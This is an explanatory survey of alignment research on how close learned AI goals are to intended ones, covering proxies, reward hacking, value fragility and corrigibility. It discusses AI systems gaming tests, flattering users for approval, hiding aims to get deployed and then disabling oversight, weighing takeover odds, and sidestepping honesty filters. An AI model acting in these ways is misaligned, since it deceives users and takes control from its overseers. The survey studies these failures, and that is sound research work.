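# Conceptual closeness and outcome closeness of the goals AI systems learn

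## What it means for a learned goal to be close to the intended one

The *intended goal* of an AI system is what its designers want it to pursue. Its *learned goal* is what the trained system actually pursues, so far as a goal describes its behavior well. Modern systems acquire their goals through training rather than having designers write them in by hand, so the two goals can differ, sometimes in ways that look slight. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, disagree about how much a slight difference matters. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because "close" can mean at least five different things.

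### How training selects a goal

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and a *reward function* scores each step or state, with higher scores being better. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that control how it turns inputs into outputs, to make highly rewarded actions more likely. The result is a *policy*, a rule that determines what the system does in each situation. The algorithm uses only what the system did and what reward followed, not why the system did it.

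*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, builds a general account on the fact that training strengthens whatever patterns of computation lead to well-rewarded behavior, and that quite different patterns can do so. Its example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates the work. An agent that aims at reward itself would do well, and so would an agent with an unrelated long-term aim, if it seeks a high score in order to be deployed with that aim intact. An agent with a mix of narrower habits, such as passing tests and scoring well with the reward model, could do equally well. The intended goal may even earn less reward than these alternatives. If some of the tests are wrong, an agent that cares only about the correct ones earns less than an agent that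 passes them all.

A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains why this matters after training. The agent with the long-term aim would have a reason to disable oversight once it could, while the patchwork might never do anything so novel. The post also acknowledges that the model has a large gap because it leaves out what happens when an AI system reflects on its own motivations, which might be the main thing that shapes them.

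In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. In those mazes, going to the cheese and going to the corner meant taking the same path. If total reward in a maze lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is elsewhere in a share α of the training mazes, a policy that always heads for the corner earns at most α less reward on average than the best possible policy. In practice, training stops within some small margin ε of the best possible average reward, so when α is no larger than ε, training can stop at the corner-seeking policy and still count as a success.

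In their experiments, standard training kept producing agents that sought the corner until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In another maze task, where the rival goal was to reach a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% of mazes with the cheese away from the dish was enough. This tenfold difference between two toy tasks suggests that no single percentage is safe for every task.

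Adding more telling situations helps only if the designers can reward the right behavior in them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study a case where they cannot. An AI system answers questions about the weather from readings of temperature, rain and wind. The developers cannot observe whether the sun was shining, so their feedback cannot depend on it directly. An honest system reports its own best estimate, while a rival system gives whatever answer the human evaluators would judge true. Both can earn full marks as long as the evaluators judge correctly. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy whose feedback depends only on behavior is certain to produce the honest system, even if all feedback during training is correct. The theorem leaves open how likely training is to produce the honest system, which may matter more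 in practice.

When the training record is consistent with several goals, the one a system learns seems not to be entirely random. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach one object of a fixed color and shape, such as a red cross. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, a choice that training had not determined. Scores fitted to some of the pairs, one per object, correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the held-out pairs. Shape usually affected the choice more than color. When Brown and Young later trained an agent on a second object, it tended to keep its preference for features of the first. These were small networks in small mazes, but the results show that an ambiguous training record can still produce a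 fairly definite goal, one that favors features the network learns easily.

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the word "goal". *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The essay on behavioral selection is also cautious. It treats a "motivation" as a model of a system's inputs and outputs, and doesn't claim that the system has anything like a goal inside it. That reading is enough for most of what follows. For example, a list of scores describes Brown and Young's agents well, whatever their networks are doing.

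### Regret, proxies and strong optimization

*Regret* is the value lost, by the intended reward, compared with the best that could have been done. Write V(π) for the total intended reward that a policy π can expect to collect, usually with later rewards counting for less. Then

regret(π) = max V(π′) − V(π),

where the maximum runs over all available policies π′. A regret of zero means that no policy could have done better. The comparison is always with what was possible, so the same policy can have no regret in one environment and a great deal in another.

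A *proxy* is a goal or measure that stands in for the intended one and agrees with it in some situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy relative to a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. For example, a designer who wants short commutes might reward average speed, because the two go together under typical human driving. The definition excludes cases such as the true reward with its sign flipped, but it places no condition on states that the base policy never reaches, where the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount. If optimizing the proxy then brings less true reward than the base policy did, Laidlaw and colleagues call the result *reward hacking*. More loosely, the term means scoring well on a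 reward or test in a way that defeats its purpose.

*Strong optimization* is search over many options that reliably finds the ones that score highest on the pursued goal. The simplest version is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a model, scores each with the proxy, and keeps the top one. With N = 1 there is no optimization, and it gets stronger as N increases. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a known upper limit on how far this can move a model from its starting behavior. The limit is log(N) − (N−1)/N in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is about 1.8 for 16 draws and 5.9 for a thousand, so the distance grows slowly even as the search gets much larger.

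*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) takes the same idea to its extreme. It considers only the options whose proxy score falls in the top fraction, and examines whether the intended goal still benefits as that fraction shrinks toward zero. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once someone optimizes it. The law has harmless exceptions, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a very simple one. A proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, however large, is wrong about every output by the same amount but still ranks them all correctly, so picking the best of N by that proxy is the same as picking by the true reward.

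### Five senses of closeness

With these terms in place, the five senses are as follows.

- *Conceptual closeness* is how similar two goals seem when people describe them. A researcher could measure it by asking people to rate pairs of written descriptions.
- *Parameter distance* is how far apart the weights of two networks are. One subtracts one set of weights from the other and takes the size of the difference.
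- *Representation distance* is how differently two networks, or a network and people, encode the same things internally. For two networks, the usual method is to feed both the same inputs and compare their activations, the values that arise in the layers between input and output.
- *Behavioral distance* is how often, or how strongly, two systems act differently on a given set of situations. One can count the disagreements, or compute the KL divergence between the two systems' output probabilities.
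- *Outcome distance* is how much worse the result is, by the intended goal, when a system pursues the learned goal instead. Regret measures it.

Conceptual closeness and outcome distance apply to goals directly. The other three compare systems, so they require a network that pursues the intended goal to compare with the trained one, and researchers usually don't have one. In practice, they compare a model with an earlier version of itself or with human choices on a sample of cases.

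Two networks can be close in one sense and far apart in another. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show this in *Not all solutions are created equal* for a network that multiplies its input first by one weight matrix, W₁, and then by another, W₂. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the product of the two matrices unchanged, and therefore every output. With a single unit in each layer, for example, weights of 2 and 3 multiply an input by 6, and so do weights of 200 and 0.03. The parameter distance between these two networks is large, but their behavioral distance is zero. Braun and colleagues also chose weights that arranged a network's internal representations in the shape of an elephant, and the network still placed items correctly in an unrelated hierarchy.

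Different representations can support the same function, and the same representations can support different functions. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), makes both points about neural networks in general. But Braun and colleagues found that a network which has to tolerate noise in its own weights must use representations that reflect its task. Representations that don't reflect the task are therefore possible, but they may not be typical of networks that have to be robust.

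In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how well parameter, representation and behavioral distance predict forgetting. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, trained it further on a digit task alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. They scored each predictor by R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for. Changes in the weights reached between 0.34 and 0.58, depending on the measure, and changes in activations reached 0.52 to 0.55. KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the digit task reached 0.96.

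That result clearly favors behavioral measures, but with qualifications. Euclidean distance between output distributions, another behavioral measure in the same experiment, scored only 0.56, about the same as the internal measures. In experiments with language models, the figure for KL divergence fell to 0.71. Forgetting a skill is also a different failure from pursuing the wrong goal, so the result is at most suggestive about goals.

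### Same behavior, different outcome

Even a perfect match in behavior can hide a large difference in outcome. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a case in which an agent can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. These rankings come from the paper, but the values below do not and are only illustrative.

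| State | Intended value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 |

When A is available, an agent that pursues either goal goes to A, so behavioral distance is zero and regret is 1 − 1 = 0. More trials with A available would not distinguish the two goals.

If A is removed, the agent with the learned goal goes to C, which is worth 0 to the user, instead of B, which is worth 0.9, so its regret is 0.9. Removing A changes the agent's options but neither goal. Removing B or C instead would have left the agent at A with no regret, so a tester who removed one state at random would have missed the error two times out of three.

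Behavior can also make a problem look worse than it is. Suppose the intended values of A and B were 1 and 0.99, and the agent learned them in reverse. It would go to the wrong state every time but lose only 0.01. Regret also depends on the environment. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy has zero regret, however bad the learned goal. They propose measuring the distance between the reward functions themselves.

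Designers intend an AI assistant to benefit its users, but they often train it on people's approval, which is much easier to collect. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that users rated an assistant instructed to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than more agreeable versions of the same model, though the final quality of the users' writing did not differ significantly.

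The other case is code, where designers want a correct program and use automated tests as a proxy for correctness. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found in *SpecBench* that coding agents could pass visible tests of individual features and still fail hidden tests that combined those features.

In both cases the proxy is close to the intended goal in description, and often in behavior. Some writers hold that even a gap this small could mean losing almost everything of value once a capable system optimizes hard enough, a claim known as *value fragility*. Others expect close goals to produce close outcomes. Either way, anyone who argues from "the learned goal is close to the intended one" to "the outcome will be acceptable" has to say which of the five senses of "close" the argument needs.

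## The view that a small error in a goal can lose almost everything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out this view in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He holds that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that reliably inherits human morals and metamorals in detail. Metamorals are roughly the standards by which people revise their moral views. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that, under certain conditions, some goals close to the intended one are disastrous. They credit Yudkowsky with this use of "fragile".

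Yudkowsky's examples each keep nearly all of human value and leave out one thing. A mind without boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they refer to anything real, so it would feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends while doing neither. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on conscious experience, which would leave nobody to enjoy them. He admits he isn't sure whether this last case is possible. He writes, "A single blow and all value shatters", but adds that only some blows would do this.

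Yudkowsky thinks that expecting a very intelligent mind to notice and correct the mistake misunderstands where values come from. A mind without boredom would not object to repetition, so it would have no reason to change. It also wouldn't need boredom to be effective, because an efficient agent explores only as long as exploring is useful and then keeps using the best option it has found. On his account, the human wish for novelty for its own sake is a quirk of evolution that other minds needn't share.

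The thesis is about futures, not about any particular AI design. It doesn't predict what neural networks learn in training or specify how small an error must be to be harmless. Yudkowsky would welcome a strange future, even a galactic civilization of beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, as long as its values descended from human ones.

### From one missing value to any small difference

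A goal that lacks only boredom is conceptually close to human values, since written lists of the two would match on almost every line. But deleting a whole item is a particular kind of small error, a point the philosopher Joe Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace in *An even deeper atheism*. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky sometimes makes a stronger claim, that the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly if someone began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness.

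*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) presents the general claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. If agents A and B have slightly different values, B should by default expect little from a future that A has optimized very hard. Either agent can be the AI, so the claim can also apply to an AI system facing a future optimized by humans, which is why Carlsmith uses it to study an AI system's reasons for seizing power.

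The claim has exceptions. Carlsmith gives the example of two goals, "make at least one paperclip" and "maximize paperclips". An agent with the first goal would be quite happy in a universe full of paperclips, but an agent with the second would see a universe with one paperclip as almost a total loss.

Carlsmith separates value fragility from "extremely non-convergent reflection", his name for the claim that two agents whose desires and convictions differ slightly will still have at least somewhat different values after each has thought them through. Either claim could be true without the other. If value is fragile but reflection converges, a slightly wrong starting point may do no harm, because the system could reach the right values before it optimizes for anything. If both claims are true, small differences at the start lead the two agents to create futures that are nearly worthless by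 each other's standards.

The case for divergence starts with Yudkowsky's argument that wrong beliefs can be corrected when their predictions fail, whereas nothing similar corrects a goal that fits every training case and goes wrong elsewhere. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the first AI minds to be tangles of conflicting parts, with eventual aims that depend on how they resolve those conflicts. Carlsmith's best guess is that reflection is not extremely non-convergent, because small variations on one person would often end up with the same values. That seems plausible, but an AI system probably starts out much less similar to any person than a small variation on that person would be.

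### How the correlation fails

The closest thing Carlsmith has seen to a formal argument for fragility is "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law about extreme options. Invented numbers for human approval and human benefit can illustrate it.

Suppose an assistant chooses among a hundred ordinary answers and rates each by how much the user will approve of it. People mostly approve of answers that help them, so approval and benefit rise together. The most approved answer scores 9 out of 10 for approval and about 9 for benefit to the user.

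Now suppose the assistant searches a billion answers. This larger set includes some that an ordinary assistant would never produce, such as a message written to exploit one reader's vanity. A few of these score 10 for approval, whether or not they benefit the user. A weak search would rarely find one, but a strong search reliably does, and picks it because 10 is higher than 9. If the message is worth 1 to the user, the assistant has gained one point of approval and the user has lost eight points of benefit.

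The argument requires that the two goals disagree on some strange options and that the learned goal score some of those options highest, since the search would not select them otherwise. If the two goals agreed closely on every option, including the extreme ones, the option that maximized one would score nearly as high as possible on the other.

In Carlsmith's sketch, the correlation between how well an option meets the learned goal and how well it meets the intended one disappears at the extreme. The best estimate of the intended value of the learned goal's best option is then the average value of a random option. Yudkowsky thinks a random arrangement of matter is worth nothing, and on that assumption almost everything is lost. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering might be fairly content with a random universe, since most arrangements of matter contain no suffering. So how fragile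 value is depends on the intended goal as well as the error.

Carlsmith says the sketch needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks. A complete break is also a strong assumption for two goals that share most of their content, as the goals in Yudkowsky's examples do.

### Competition for resources

A failed correlation explains why a system might be indifferent to what people want, but not why it would interfere with those things. The usual explanation is that the system's goal and the things people want require the same limited resources.

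Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Each state of the world has several attributes that a person cares about, such as advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being on a recommendation site. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on a shared budget. The system optimizes a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed budget to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score better.

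How much value this loses depends on how the attributes combine. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can go below zero, and together they must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Neth takes total value to be x + y. The last column of the table adds a different assumption, that value is x × y.

| State | Happiness | Beauty | Value as a sum | Value as a product |
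|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best balanced state | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 11.0 |
| Happiness alone maximized | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 0 |

With a sum, the system that ignores beauty still achieves 64% of the best possible value, but with a product it achieves none, even though the budget and the omission are the same. Yudkowsky's examples need something like the product, because the other good things are supposed to count for nothing without, for example, consciousness. This seems right for consciousness on many moral views. It is less obvious for boredom, because a universe that repeats one wonderful experience might still be worth something.

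Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Neth objects that these conditions exclude any value function that limits how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail in such cases too. He also points out that the minimum can protect people. Starting from x = y = 2, a total of 4, maximizing happiness alone improves matters slightly, because beauty can fall by only 2.

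Neth's own condition is weaker. If the world now has some of an omitted attribute, and every state with the minimum of that attribute is worse than the present, then maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Starting from x = y = 3 meets this condition, since the total falls from 6 to 4.25. The condition is plausible, but it supports only the conclusion that people end up worse off than now, not that almost nothing of worth remains. It also doesn't establish how soon the decline begins.

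### Paperclips and other people

The standard example of a misaligned AI system, one that turns the universe into paperclips, is a poor illustration of a *small* error because wanting paperclips is nothing like having human values. Even mild optimization for paperclips produces very little that people want. Carlsmith worries that this example makes fragility seem more obvious than it is, and suggests thinking instead of a system that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. It is much less clear how hard that system would have to optimize before it acted radically differently from one with the right concepts. While choosing among fairly ordinary actions, the two may behave much alike.

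Humans are a better test, because their values really are similar but still differ. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a life of perfect experiences inside a machine, or the best experience repeated forever, which are futures that Yudkowsky treats as worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree on many everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But at the extreme, classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians want an empty one. Carlsmith illustrates this with an image from the writer Scott Alexander, of train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then run to opposite ends of the map.

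If differences of this size are enough to destroy nearly all value, putting a person instead of a machine in control of the future wouldn't make it safe, and "human values" wouldn't name a single target that designers could aim at. Each person would have reason to fear everyone else's ideal future, and even the one they themselves would choose after reading a book or falling in love had slightly changed their values. Carlsmith doesn't endorse this conclusion, but he raises it because the extremal Goodhart argument, as he states it, sets no lower limit on the differences to which it applies.

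One response is that most people would converge on the same values after reflection. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another response is that some differences in values still allow a good future under strong optimization. Carlsmith would not be surprised if the futures other people would choose on reflection turned out to be pretty great by his own standards. If so, slightly different values do not always lead to a nearly worthless future, and defenders of the argument need to explain which differences are dangerous and why an AI system's would be among them.

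Some recent work in moral philosophy supports a form of fragility between human views. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), argues that most plausible moral views are "fussy": under each such view, only a narrow range of outcomes achieves most of the value possible by its standards. This is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's, because a future can miss most of the possible value and still be far better than the present.

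People can also be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim for it. A companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers try to build them. This is only partly reassuring for AI training, because engineers can see whether an aircraft flies, but designers who reward approval may not be able to tell a system that seeks benefit from one that seeks approval.

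### Strong optimization as the danger

*Take Goodhart Seriously* restates the worry with less emphasis on which human value might go missing and more on how strongly the proxy is optimized. It treats a proxy score as the true value plus a gap, and draws on results about whether the highest scores come from a high true value or a large gap. This depends mainly on their tails, meaning how often each takes extreme values.

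Suppose the true value and the gap are independent and both follow bell curves of the same width. An option that scores 10 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 5 points above average in true value. The other half of the apparent gain comes from the gap, but harder optimization still helps. If extreme gaps are instead much more common than extreme true values, the highest scores come almost entirely from the gap, and the expected true value falls back toward the average. That is close to Carlsmith's random option. The expected true value can fall *below* the average only if the gap and the true value are dependent. Competition for resources could make them dependent if the options with the largest gaps also use up what the intended goal needs.

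The paper assumes that general-purpose AI is probably in one of the bad cases, because the gap can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves open. Nobody can check this directly, since measuring the gap would require a formula for the true goal. Researchers have also proved the underlying results only for certain families of distributions. Ignorance about the tails is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the bad case is the usual one. The further claim that a bad proxy leads to loss of human control relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek resources and resist being shut down. The paper cites critics who dispute this idea.

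The paper's formulas also describe optimization by the training process, which selects among possible models, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about a finished system that searches among possible futures. Training can push a model to a very high reward without making the model itself search hard for extreme outcomes. The paper proposes stopping training early or limiting the model's capacity, but these remedies restrict a finished system's search only indirectly, by making the system less capable.

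## The view that near goals usually give near outcomes

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, objects that Yudkowsky's examples delete whole items from human values. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she argues that such examples imply little about smaller errors, which are the kind she expects from a system that has learned from a lot of data.

Grace compares human values to faces, which are "fragile" in the same sense because a face without a nose no longer looks normal. But networks that have learned to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. Grace shows eight generated faces, without picking out good ones, and admits she once saw one made of neon green goo. Adults writing down human values from memory can forget boredom, just as children drawing faces from memory can forget the nose. She guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan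 in 2009, and that people kept Yudkowsky's conclusion after machine learning had changed the plan.

One weakness of the comparison is that a face generator produces typical faces, while a system that optimizes hard looks for extreme options. When researchers search without added constraints for the image that most strongly activates part of an image network, they tend to get noise, even if the network labels ordinary photographs well. So the faces are evidence that networks learn complicated things accurately in ordinary cases. That still counts against the idea that a learned version of human values would lack a major part.

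### How close is close enough

Grace also questions whether human values are a single point. People would probably still differ somewhat after unlimited reflection, so "human values" covers a region. If an AI system's values fell inside that region, its control of the long-run future would be no worse, in expectation, than control by some other person. Even one person might reach different values depending on arbitrary details of how they reflected, and a slightly misaligned system could match one of those versions. A larger region contains values whose holders would behave tolerably under the right incentives, as even quite evil people mostly do when it suits them. Grace expects this region to shrink as systems become more capable.

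This makes the AI system comparable to another person, but it doesn't make either of them safe if similar human values also lead to very different outcomes when taken to the extreme. Grace accepts that you might lose a great deal if your ideal future were far better than another person's and you had expected to get some share of it. But she says you should then worry about more general problems than AI.

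Grace calls the distance between the intended values and the learned ones *d*, and asks whether it is small enough. Training on a finite number of examples increases *d*, and so does deception, since a system that behaves well only in order to be deployed could have almost any goal. If developers prevent such deception, she finds it plausible that *d* is very small. People also seem to learn their values partly from examples, so the differences among people give a rough idea of how much error to expect, and more data should reduce that error.

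Grace adds that she cannot describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. Having a slightly different concept of justice or valuing satisfaction a little too much relative to joy doesn't seem to qualify. One candidate she considers is a system that infers from how often people do nothing that they want the world to stay as it is, and so crushes every effort to improve it.

That candidate shows a gap in the argument about data. More examples of people doing nothing would only make the system more confident in its mistake. Similarly, an assistant that learns from people's approval will model approval more accurately with more data, but the extra data won't remove any difference between approval and benefit. Grace's d shrinks reliably only when the data record what the designers want.

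### The 2e bound

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a condition under which a slightly wrong goal is certain to be good enough. Let u be the true utility and u′ the proxy, and suppose that they differ by at most e at *every* option. Let x\* be the best option by the true utility, and x′ the option that the proxy scores highest. Then

u(x′) ≥ u′(x′) − e ≥ u′(x\*) − e ≥ u(x\*) − 2e.

The first inequality holds because the proxy can overrate x′ by at most e. The second holds because no option has a higher proxy score than x′, and the third because the proxy can underrate x\* by at most e. Maximizing the proxy therefore loses at most 2e of true utility.

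Suppose the proxy's score is never off by more than e = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best available answer has a true value of 0.90. The proxy scores that answer at least 0.85. Another answer can beat it only by scoring above 0.85, which requires a true value above 0.80. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score therefore loses at most 0.10.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of options. The greatest possible loss is 0.10 whether the system searches a hundred answers or a billion, so strongly optimizing a goal that is nearly right everywhere does no serious harm. The bound also extends to a sequence of steps. If a task has 100 steps, each worth between 0 and 1, and the proxy is off by at most 0.05 at each, then the proxy total and the true total differ by at most 5 and the loss is at most 10. That loss is modest if the best possible total is near 100, but it could be all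 of the achievable value if the best possible total is 10.

The flattering message from the earlier example breaks the condition. It scored 10 out of 10 for approval and 1 for benefit, an error of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. With e = 0.9, the bound allows a loss of up to 1.8, so it guarantees nothing, because no loss on this scale can exceed 1.

Wentworth concludes that Goodhart problems are failures of generalization, not of approximation. The proxy fits well in one region but isn't even roughly right outside it. For example, passing tests may be a good guide to correctness among programs that people wrote while honestly trying to solve the task. But a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers passes every test and may be useless on any other input.

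This helps the optimist because nobody has to specify human values exactly, and a small error is harmless if it is small everywhere. A limit on the error is sufficient but not necessary, since harder optimization still helped in the earlier case where true value and the proxy's error followed independent bell curves and the error had no upper limit.

But e is the *largest* error over all the options the system could choose, including options nobody has thought of, so e can be large even if the error is small for almost every option. A test on a sample of ordinary cases estimates the average error on such cases. Grace's evidence about faces is of this kind, so it makes a small average error plausible but leaves the largest error unknown.

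Wentworth takes little comfort from predictions that learned values will probably be close. He compares this to designing the world's largest bridge. An assistant reports that earlier bridges of the same design stood up, so a larger one probably will too, but a responsible engineer would still want to simulate the new bridge before building it. Grace is predicting what training usually produces, while Wentworth wants to know what designers can verify before they rely on a system, so someone could accept her prediction and still not want to rely heavily on it.

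### Goals that leave room for other people

Carlsmith takes value fragility seriously, but his writing on it describes several kinds of goals for which the problem disappears or weakens. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he also argues that AI systems with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter.

One is a goal that takes few resources to satisfy, like the earlier example of making at least one paperclip. How easily a goal is satisfied affects an AI system's reasons to seize control as well as what it would do afterward. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed attempt at 0. If it values a future that people control at 0.99, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 99%. A system that wants to use every available resource might value the same future at only 0.01, so a 2% chance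 of success would be enough.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI system will probably have a large, complicated mix of preferences. At least one is likely to be open-ended, so the system could always satisfy it slightly better with more matter and energy. Carlsmith thinks the book gives no strong argument that AI systems will have so many different preferences. He adds that a system that slightly wants more resources may still not try to take over, because it may also dislike the necessary steps or fear the consequences of failure. His answer works best for systems of intermediate ability, because if takeover were certain to succeed and had no downsides for the system, even gaining the last 1% would be a reason to attempt it.

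Another exception is a system that cares somewhat about how things go by other people's standards. When such a system optimizes hard, it produces some of what those people value. Whether a small amount of concern is enough depends on the form it takes. Suppose a system has 1,000 units of resources and gives people's interests 1% of the weight it gives its own aim. If every extra unit is worth as much as the last, it spends all 1,000 on its own aim. If the value of each side's share instead grows with the logarithm of its size, people get about 10 units, which could be plenty if each unit is a star system.

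Carlsmith is sympathetic to the objection that this kind of concern is also a narrow target. A system that cares about people's interests but has the wrong idea of them might optimize very hard for the wrong thing. People may also have developed their concern for others through accidents of evolution that AI training won't repeat. He considers it an open question how accidental human niceness is.

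Fragility is also weaker for values that focus on avoiding bad things. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering could be fairly content with a universe full of paperclips. But this exception applies only when that person is judging the outcome. A powerful system with the same values might prefer an empty universe to one with people in it, which most people would consider a catastrophe. Most designers want good things to exist as well as bad things to be absent.

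### Slightly wrong concepts of honesty

Carlsmith's example of a system with slightly wrong concepts of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty is closer to what developers try to build. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* develops the honesty part by comparing a system that cares about honesty with one that cares about a nearby concept, which he calls "schmonesty". Both behave honestly in training, and neither is trying to deceive its developers, but the concepts differ in certain other cases. If the first system is safe because it refuses to lie for power, is the second one dangerous?

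A small difference between two concepts need not lead to very different outcomes. Two people, Bob and Sally, might disagree about whether bizarre hypothetical acts count as honest while agreeing about nearly all everyday cases. If you trust Sally in some unusual situation, the difference between her concept and Bob's makes you less certain about Bob, but it doesn't mean you should expect him to lie. The difference leads to catastrophe only if the two concepts disagree in situations that actually arise, and even then the result may be merely odd.

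Carlsmith thinks small errors matter less here because honesty works as a filter. An honest person usually doesn't search for the most honest act possible, but rules out acts that fail a basic standard of honesty and chooses among the rest for other reasons. He compares this with recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs. A slightly wrong concept of a cat may be good enough for that, but not for creating the most catlike image possible. Even if a system did search for the act that best fit a slightly wrong concept of honesty ("schmonesty"), Carlsmith sees no general reason why that act would involve taking over the world, whereas power is useful for nearly any long-term goal.

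He acknowledges a serious difficulty. A system that also pursues a demanding goal has reason to look for gaps in the filter. If it will not lie, it may find a plan that does the same damage without technically lying, a problem known as the "nearest unblocked neighbor". The search for the best plan then pushes toward the cases where honesty and schmonesty differ, which are much harder for the filter than a sample of unfamiliar photographs. The rule also needs the right weight. If it is too weak, a large enough gain will override it, and if it is too strong, the system may become so focused on avoiding any risk of lying that it is no longer useful.

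These problems also affect a system with a perfectly human concept of honesty. Carlsmith assumes that the designers have solved them for the first system, and asks only how much worse the second is. So the example is good evidence that a concept doesn't have to be exact, but it doesn't show how hard it is to make even the exact concept work reliably.

### Errors that people can correct later

People may be able to correct even an error that matters. Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argues that an agent which sufficiently understands and respects people's desire for autonomy and control would presumably ask before doing anything drastic and irreversible. People could then refuse, and correct its goal later. He thinks this holds even if AI capabilities increase very quickly. Such an agent could misunderstand much of what people value, as long as it respected their wish to stay in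 charge.

Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it accepts correction, including being shut down or having its goals changed. Carlsmith contrasts this with what Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign" AI, one that people could safely let optimize the future without further human input. For the purposes of his essay, Carlsmith accepts that a sovereign's long-term values would have to be exactly right, or at least give real weight to something that was, but he denies that designers need to build one. He has not seen an argument that corrigibility is fragile in the same way. Such an argument would have to show that a system that made decisions slightly differently, but behaved the same in training, would probably seize power.

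Grace had made a related point in an earlier post. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can keep modifying and replacing them, and the outcome depends on whether correction is faster than the growth of AI influence. Some existing corporations and political processes don't share broad human values, and laws and social pressure limit the damage they do. She didn't think it obvious that imperfectly aligned AI would be worse. But these limits work partly because no single actor is far more powerful than the rest, and that may change.

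The correctability argument also faces the problem of near goals, because the system has to learn respect for human control and can learn something close to it instead. An assistant that learned to seek approval might always ask permission but word its requests in whatever way was most likely to get a yes, so people would keep their veto only formally. A deceptive system would be worse, because it could hide the errors that people needed to correct.

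Max Harms, an alignment researcher, proposes training AI systems for corrigibility alone, with no moral values or other goals. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that current training works against this because virtually every training run also rewards models for persisting, acquiring resources and not being shut down. Byrnes has worked on a different approach, which uses human social and moral drives as a starting point for AI motivations. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AI systems probably can too. It also acknowledges that nobody knows what code would produce good social motivations. Neither Harms nor Byrnes assumes that training produces respect for people by default.

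### The case from current language models

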